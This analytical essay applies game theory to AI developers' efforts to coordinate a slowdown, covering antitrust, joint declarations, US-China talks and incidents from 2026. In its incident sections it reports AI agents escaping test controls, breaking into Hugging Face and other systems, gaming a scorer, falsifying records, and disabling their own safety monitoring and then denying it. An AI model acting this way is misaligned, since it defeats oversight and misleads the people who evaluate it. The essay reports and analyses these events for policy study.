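Aumann's agreement theorem does not apply to every pair of conflicting interviews. In one of Aumann's examples, two people know each other's estimates and still differ, because one is not sure what the other believes about her estimate. Executives who have only read each other's remarks in the press may be in the same position, and talking directly could still bring their estimates closer. If they still disagree openly after that, the worried executive knows that the rival sees little danger and will race.

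### Antitrust law

Rivals who announce their plans to each other may also face legal trouble. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law discourages cheap talk between competitors about prices. Two firms that agree to cut output and raise prices are in much the same position as two developers that promise to pace. If a breach would end the deal, each may do best by keeping it, but each wants the other to cut output whether or not it plans to do so itself. If Aumann were right, invitations to collude would be harmless. The law rests on the premise that they can work, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support that premise.

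On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

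According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened in public on a single day. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each replied in agreement. Publicly answering a rival by name is a good way to create common knowledge, but the plaintiffs present this exchange as an illegal deal.

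The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. On this view, a developer could safely publish its evidence and act on it alone, and the legal risk begins when rivals state a shared intention. The line is not very clear, however, because the complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort.

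Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to mediate safety talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them, through a narrow antitrust waiver that would not require officials to take part. Altman said that OpenAI welcomed federal safety standards but did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. The two positions are compatible if they concern different steps. A company can let in evaluators without anyone else's agreement, but Amodei also wanted laboratories to set common limits on the rate of progress, which they cannot do separately.

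Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation even if no court forbids it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even where they are clearly beneficial. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, has urged the antitrust agencies to issue clearer guidance on several kinds of AI collaboration, including safety testing.

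The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, regularly puts antitrust questions to a panel that includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt Report* (2025). Its *Antitrust* page describes contributors weighing whether safety cooperation between competitors fits existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. Clearer guidance could make it safer for developers to share test results. It would do less for a joint promise to slow down, unless regulators stated that competitors may lawfully make one.

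## Have joint declarations and expert reports made AI danger common knowledge?

Since 2023, scientists, executives and governments have signed public documents about the dangers of AI. To support restraint, such a document needs the signatures of the people who decide how fast AI advances. It also needs a statement of whether they would slow down, because a developer can know that its rivals see the danger and still not know what they would do about it. The best-known documents from before 2026 each lacked either those signatures or that statement.

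| Document | Who signed | What they stated | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Laboratories should stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of AI scientists, and the heads of those three laboratories | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Meta's leaders |
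| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together | Companies, which attended but did not sign |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Tens of thousands of people, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | The heads of the leading laboratories |

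The pause letter asked for roughly what a player in a stag hunt would want, a pause that was public, verifiable and included all the key actors. But most of those actors did not sign, and Musk, who did, announced a new AI company less than four months later. Refusing to sign was not good evidence of what someone believed about the danger, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then.

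Two months after the letter, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis did all sign the extinction statement. It is one 22-word sentence, so it was hard to misread, and each could see the others' names. From then on, it was close to common knowledge among the three that they all publicly regarded extinction as a serious risk. They kept racing, which didn't contradict the statement, since it gives no probability or date and does not mention speed.

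### How a consensus report can establish disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Unlike a joint declaration, it has no signatories endorsing a position. Bengio chairs the group of more than 100 experts who write it. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international bodies comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. Where experts disagree, the writers describe the range of opinion instead of settling on one estimate.

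The second edition, published in February 2026, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause this, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control is. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. According to Bengio, the United States declined to back this edition, though it had supported the first.

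A report like this can make expert disagreement common knowledge. Without it, an executive who dismisses the risk can assume that most serious experts do too, and a worried executive can assume that most are worried too. Anyone who accepts the report has to drop both assumptions, and can expect its other readers to have done the same.

That may not help two developers much in deciding whether to pace. Each will pace only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that danger is high and its rival paces. Suppose one camp of experts puts the probability of high danger at 90 percent and the other at 30. A developer that trusts the second camp races. One that trusts the first, but thinks its rival equally likely to trust either, sees at most a 45 percent chance that both conditions hold, so it races too.

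### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need the option to slow development, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

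John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His wording is careful, since the signatories agreed only that a brake might be needed and should exist. People can believe this without wanting anyone to use the brake yet.

Eight of the first 20 people on the list are at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. None of the 20 works for Musk's company or a Chinese developer, and Amodei is the only one who runs a leading laboratory. An executive could learn from the list that the people building a rival's models share the concern. But most of the 20 do not decide how fast their employer moves, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

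### Nine hours in September

The decision-makers themselves spoke on 12 September. Amodei's essay gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps:

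1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The second and third steps were proposals. Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean halting training.

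Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. Because the replies were public and named Amodei or his essay, each of the four could hardly doubt that the other three had seen the exchange. The exchange was a better basis for common knowledge than the extinction statement because it concerned speed as well as danger.

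It was still vague about speed. Hassabis endorsed the direction and said the details needed working out, and Berkowitz doubted that the four meant the same thing by "slow". Altman expected progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). None of the four set a date or a rate that a rival could hold him to.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow there, said the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In the terms used here, that is closer to a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma a company would race even with the assurance. Martin also pointed to pressure from investors. AI stocks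 fell in the week after the essay, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The endorsements could achieve only so much because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown and no Chinese developer joined in. If one racer is enough to cancel everyone else's restraint, Zuckerberg's refusal may matter more than four endorsements. Berkowitz saw no similar change of mood in China. Amodei himself wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, because the Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

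### Washington and Beijing publish the same sentence

Two weeks later, the American and Chinese governments announced a joint arrangement in nearly identical words. The White House published its statement late on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government said that the two had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due no later than November, and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents.

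In May, after an earlier summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese governments had given different accounts. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States had issued no similar statement. When only one side announces something, the other can still deny it or describe something else. By September both governments had publicly committed to the same account, and each could see that the other had done so.

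Even then, the United States and China did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, Donald Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Experts had already discussed a more important term, "loss of control". More than 30 Chinese and American participants compared what they meant by it at an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

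The incident channel could matter more than the dialogue. A live conversation between officials avoids the problem in the electronic mail game, because each can hear that the other has understood. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, and in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A month without alerts would be evidence that nothing serious had happened only if the two governments had agreed on a threshold.

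Bessent set modest aims for the November round. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan did not commit either side to slowing development.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

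In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. So the two governments moved closer to agreement on accidents and military use, but China had little reason to expect the United States to slow its AI development.

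### A wider accord with less in it

On 29 September, between the two summits, Trump gathered the heads of American technology companies at the White House. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord recommends strong internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Several of the six companies' existing practices met parts of it.

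Zuckerberg signed the accord two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. He could do so because its recommendations do not include one, and a developer could follow all of them and still race. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is almost the reverse of Amodei's claim that safety requires companies to limit their speed together.

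Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Rivals who sign the same document but describe it so differently have not created much common knowledge about what they will do next. The most useful provision may be that the companies' representatives are to meet regularly to work out standards, which will give them more chances to learn what the others mean.

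In November, Amodei (2026) tried to fill the gap with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The law's fifth element is pacing the frontier itself. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps towards following the rest voluntarily.

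A law would address the weakness of the September endorsements because it would also bind Meta. It would not bind China, where officials could reasonably read Amodei's essay as a plan to slow down only as far as the American lead permits. In it, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and wants Washington to refuse to loosen export controls while it negotiates over safety.

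### Do the signatories mean it?

Opponents have attacked both the case for slowing down and the motives of the people making it. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Xi's appeal by itself is little evidence that China sees much danger, because a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down.

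On the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, everyone would know this was a political stunt before an election or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Passing this test would be good evidence of a company's sincerity, but a sincere company could easily fail it, because in a stag hunt even a developer that truly fears the danger races until it can count on its rival to hold back too.

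Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei believes what he writes, though he does not trust Altman or Musk in the same way. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he considers to be winning the race, and that they will change if they ever get in the company's way. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

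Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can do their job. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He predicts that evaluators who are paid a fraction of what the staff around them earn will end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate, and he likens the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. His objection is strongest against voluntary access, and Amodei's answer is to ask governments to make access compulsory.

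Amodei responds to doubts about motives by saying that Anthropic has warned about the risks for years despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead. He also describes self-interest as part of the method, since other companies copy a safety practice if it leads recruits to choose Anthropic. He argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. That makes the promise easier to keep, but it also makes it easier for someone to promise without meaning it.

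A signature on a public warning is weaker evidence that the signer is alarmed if people who are not alarmed would often sign too. Suppose a developer has found conclusive evidence of danger and sees a 60 percent chance that its rival has too, which is too low for the developer to pace. If a rival with the evidence would always sign, and one without it would sign half the time, the rival's signature raises the chance to 75 percent, and the developer can pace if it expects an informed rival to do the same. But if a rival without the evidence would also always sign, for commercial or political reasons, the chance stays at 60 percent.

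The true figure is probably somewhere between those two cases, and it differs between documents. Executives who endorsed a slowdown in September risked lowering the value of their companies, and the endorsement soon brought an antitrust suit, whereas signing the accord pleased a president who wanted signatures and came with a lunch invitation. Rivals should therefore learn more from the endorsement than from the accord, and more still from Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in.

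### What is common knowledge now, and among whom

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have come closest to common knowledge of the danger. It is very nearly common knowledge among them that all four publicly say the danger is serious and favour a slower pace. They do not yet have common knowledge of what that pace would be, or that each would keep to it if the others did. They also all know that Zuckerberg disagrees, and the accord he signed did not require him to change his mind.

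The American and Chinese governments have common knowledge that an AI incident could be serious enough to justify a call to the other side. If Bessent's account is right, they also share a rule about human involvement in major military operations. They do not have common knowledge that racing itself is too dangerous. Trump has rejected strong regulation so openly that Beijing can be fairly sure his government will not impose a slowdown.

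Experts and the officials who read their work all know that informed people disagree widely about loss of control. The incidents of 2026 may have narrowed that disagreement since the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, but no comparable panel has yet said so.

There is no public sign that development has slowed. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a set of more autonomous products at its developer conference, and in November Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster". This does not prove that anyone broke a promise, because Altman's version of pacing is rapid progress that is still slower than it could have been, and nobody outside a company can observe how fast it could have gone. An evaluator working inside the company might be able to tell whether it held anything back.

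## Do public incidents achieve what internal laboratory evidence cannot?

A laboratory that finds alarming behaviour in its own model can keep the finding private or publish it. It loses that choice if outsiders notice the behaviour. Rivals can end up knowing very different things in these three cases, even when the behaviour is the same.

| | Kept inside the laboratory | Published by the laboratory | Witnessed by outsiders |
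|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns it | Some of the staff | Whoever reads the report | The victim, then investigators, the press and rivals |
| Who knows that others learned it | Often nobody, even inside | Rivals can guess who has read it | Rivals see each other react |
| How a sceptic discounts it | No need, since no sceptic hears of it | "An artificial test", or "marketing" | "One careless company", or "nobody was hurt" |
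| Reason to shade it | Staff may want to avoid delaying a project | The laboratory wants to look capable and responsible | Culprit and victim both have one, but each can contradict the other |

In 2026, several pieces of evidence moved from the first column to the others, often after a long delay.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that kept them offline. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates on which people found out:

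- In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff began dealing with an outage that agents had caused. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Their team repaired the system and testing resumed.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It did not know whose.
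- On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, and the next day staff connected the activity to Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

Rivals could not have acted on the May evidence, since even OpenAI's own security leaders didn't have it.

Public understanding of the break-in changed between 16 and 21 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one. Readers could have blamed a human attacker and concluded that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands. Five days later, the same break-in was evidence that a leading developer had lost control of its own agents. The next day, Fatimah's report *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) drew on three international news agencies. The coverage was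 so wide that each rival could be sure the others had heard.

OpenAI might have disclosed the attack even if Hugging Face had said nothing. But Hugging Face had its own records of more than 17,000 events and had already gone to the police, so keeping quiet would have been risky for OpenAI.

### One disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own logs (Willison, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without knowing it.

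That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth case. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and said that a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported another incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

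A public incident can therefore lead other laboratories to disclose private evidence. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to review their records too, and once two have reported their findings, people will ask whether a third that has reported nothing has reviewed its records.

However, an incident with an outside victim can still stay out of public view for months. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Until September, the breach gave other governments and developers no more warning than an internal finding would have.

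By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Rivals can learn from these cases, but OpenAI published them months after they happened and in its own words.

### What METR's investigation added

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first described the Hugging Face attack as the work of a combination of models that were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to a test. It then let three outside investigators from AI safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises.

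On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified records, though only on a small scale.

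One reaction, published the following week, was Platformer's column *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. In his September essay, Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" and linked to METR's findings. As a rival's chief executive, he could hardly have written that from OpenAI's first account.

The investigators were not fully independent. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information, although the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they admit that this affected some drafting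 and editing decisions. That pressure would tend to make a report milder, which is a reason to take the alarming findings more seriously.

### The case for warning shots

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Some people hope such incidents will do what reports and arguments have not, because an incident is vivid and everyone hears about it at once.

Altman's reaction fits this account. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause its own training. NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* reports that days after the disclosure, he said for the first time that the world might have to pace AI development.

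The blogger Scott Alexander finds this baffling. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he points out that Altman, having read all the literature on AI risk, should have expected exactly this kind of escape. Alexander has come to think that most people won't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives. He finds this somewhat depressing but also somewhat hopeful, because people do start paying attention once the problem begins.

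If Alexander is right, developers also learn something about each other from an incident. An executive who has read the arguments for years without changing course has little reason to think they changed anyone else's, but can reasonably expect a rival to have noticed 700 agents attacking another company. Neither developer has to wonder whether the other has received the news yet, unlike the children with private envelopes in the muddy children puzzle.

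The attack is also hard to dismiss as invented. Fortune (2026) reported that some people called it a marketing stunt. Alexander replies that a company would not make up an incident that forced it to stop training, though he notes that this assumes Altman is telling the full truth. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

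Even so, rivals could interpret the pause in more than one way. According to ThePrint, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in another part of its research, and a company that is behind has its own reasons to welcome a slower race. In mid-August, OpenAI's next model, Astra, was still on track for a wide release despite the pause, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181*.

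### One careless company?

A rival can accept every fact about the attack and still blame it on OpenAI's carelessness. The hosts of a TechCrunch podcast thought sloppy security was as much at fault as the model. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports them. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that giving a model the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

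Amodei answers that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if this one had happened to it. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI is uniquely careless, but a less effective one to someone who thinks the whole industry needs better-secured tests. Anthropic's four cases also happened in tests without the usual safeguards, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. A company can fix problems like these without waiting for its rivals. Two developers could take the attack very seriously, improve their security, and still not know whether the other would pace.

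Experts also disagree about what the attack shows about the models. Alexander quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who warned against treating the attack as proof that current alignment techniques fail, because OpenAI may not have used any on some of the models involved. He worried that people who claimed too much would look foolish when more evidence came out. According to The Decoder, METR argues that outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to find the root causes of such behaviour.

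The companies involved each promoted a lesson of their own, and neither lesson is a reason to slow down. Hugging Face, whose business benefits when people use openly available models, stressed that it had used one to analyse the attack after commercial models refused to help. OpenAI said that defenders need models with advanced hacking skills.

### When nobody gets hurt

A harmless incident might even make people less worried. In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen lists one possible reason to worry more after the attack and two to worry less. The attack came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, but a Chinese model seemed to have defended Hugging Face well and, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. He thinks the net effect is unclear and that few people are paying much attention to the reassuring points.

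Alexander rejects both points. He writes that the Chinese model did not defend anything, because it only studied the records after the attack had succeeded. On the lack of harm, he compares the incident to a mild cough that turns out to be the first symptom of cancer. The patient has learned that the cancer is real, and already knows that cancer gets worse.

The disagreement is about how often a *first* incident would be harmless if the danger were high. Suppose a developer initially thinks high and low danger are equally likely. It sees a 50 percent chance of an escape within a year if danger is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. News of an escape should raise its probability of high danger to 83 percent. It then learns that nobody was hurt, which it would expect 99 percent of the time if danger were low.

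If a developer would expect a harmless first escape 90 percent of the time even under high danger, seeing one lowers its estimate that danger is high only to 82 percent. If it would expect one just 30 percent of the time, the estimate drops to 60 percent. That is below two thirds, so in the two-developer example it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. Alexander's cancer patient is in the first situation. Cowen's reassuring point is strong only in something like the second. The first seems closer to the truth, because today's agents are weak compared with what their makers expect to build.

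### Fading attention and silent failures

A year before this incident, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, advised against waiting for warning shots. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that early signs will be ambiguous, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also argue that people get used to each sign, so "it won't be news" when AIs try a little harder to escape.

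They were too pessimistic on that last point about July 2026, when an escape made news worldwide. Interest was less consistent in Washington. When Altman visited Congress later that month, reporters asked him whether Hugging Face had come up, and he replied "not really", according to notes quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The heads of laboratories discussed the escape for longer, partly because of the August reports, and Amodei was still basing his argument on it in September.

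Public attention may achieve little if nobody has prepared a response. Researchers still dispute whether COVID began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that even the possibility did not lead the world to ban the riskiest virus research. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, by contrast, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months, with the help of an existing international agency. AI had no such agency in July 2026, but there was a proposal. On 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

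The most serious objection is that the worst systems may give no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people time to shut it down. A public disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people might respond by guarding against misuse or by building a smarter AI to prevent a repeat.

The 2026 cases partly support this worry. The agents in July falsified records to fool an automated scorer, but people reviewing the attack relied on the same records. In October, OpenAI described two cases of agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A more capable agent that set out to deceive people might leave no evidence to disclose.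 A developer that waits for a public incident before slowing down would then mistake the lack of one for evidence that its agents were safe.

### The incident, the statements, or both?

Expectations among the leading developers shifted between July and September, as the endorsements of a slower pace on 12 September showed. It is hard to say how much of the shift was due to the attack, because so much else happened in the same months. In his essay, Amodei put the attack second to AI's growing role in its own development. Altman told Axios (2026) in early September that he would not treat Hugging Face as "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto", and he based his call for caution on the speed of progress instead.

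Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations lists the attack as one of three causes of a broader change in public opinion. Another was a report from Anthropic on attempts to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, and the third was the accumulated effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience of AI. He also mentions researchers who warned in early September that AI could kill everyone.

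Even a perfect record of what each executive was thinking might not let us divide the credit between the attack and the statements. Suppose that before the summer a developer thought there was an 80 percent chance that danger was high, and a 60 percent chance that its rival would pace if it was. The chance of both was then 48 percent, well short of two thirds. The table shows what might have followed.

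| | Danger is high | Rival paces if so | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 60% | 48% | Race |
| Incident only | 95% | 60% | 57% | Race |
| Statements only | 80% | 80% | 64% | Race |
| Incident and statements | 95% | 80% | 76% | Pace |

With these numbers, the incident and the statements have an effect only together, so it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

The extinction statement of May 2023 is the closest thing to a test of what statements achieve on their own, and it did not stop the race. But it was vaguer than the September endorsements, and AI models were far weaker then, so it is little evidence of what those endorsements would have done without the attack.

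A comparison between executives is slightly more informative, because they all saw the same attack. Of those who endorsed a slower pace in September, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had supported some form of joint pause before the attack. Altman, whose company caused the attack, seems to have moved furthest over the summer. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown even after the attack.

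## How can more public information leave everyone worse off?

The incidents of 2026 were bad news about safety, but an honest search for evidence will sometimes turn up good news. If rival developers were holding back because they were unsure how great the danger was, a report that it is low can start a race that leaves them all worse off.

### When good news ends restraint

Suppose both developers put the probability of high danger at 0.8, have no further evidence, and are pacing. Each gets 4, whichever table applies. A developer that switched to racing alone would get 3 if danger is high and 6 if it is low, for an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6. That is less than 4, so neither switches.

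Now suppose a perfectly accurate public report is about to reveal whether danger is high. If it is, they will keep pacing and get 4 each. If it is low, they will be in the prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 2. On average they can expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, so the report costs each of them 0.4. It is free, true and easy to understand, and both developers would vote against publishing it. (The public might vote differently, since users could gain from a faster race if danger really is low.)

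Doubt supports restraint here because pacing only has to benefit a developer on average. If its rival paces, pacing gains it 1 under high danger and loses it 2 under low danger. With an 80% chance of high danger, the average gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Once the developer knows the level of danger, pacing has to benefit it at that level, and under low danger it doesn't. *Relational Communication* (2019) finds a similar effect in long-running relationships, and cites Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's general explanation that more information can add to the conditions an outcome must meet to be an equilibrium, so fewer outcomes may qualify. In a model of couples and other partners, *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (Zhang, 2026) likewise finds that encouraging evidence can end an activity that still benefits both partners on average.

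### Why the developers cannot just ignore the report

A person deciding alone cannot expect to lose from free information, since she can ignore it. A developer can also ignore the report, but it cannot make its rival do the same. If the developer paced regardless of the report while its rival raced on good news, the developer would expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, which is even less than 3.6.

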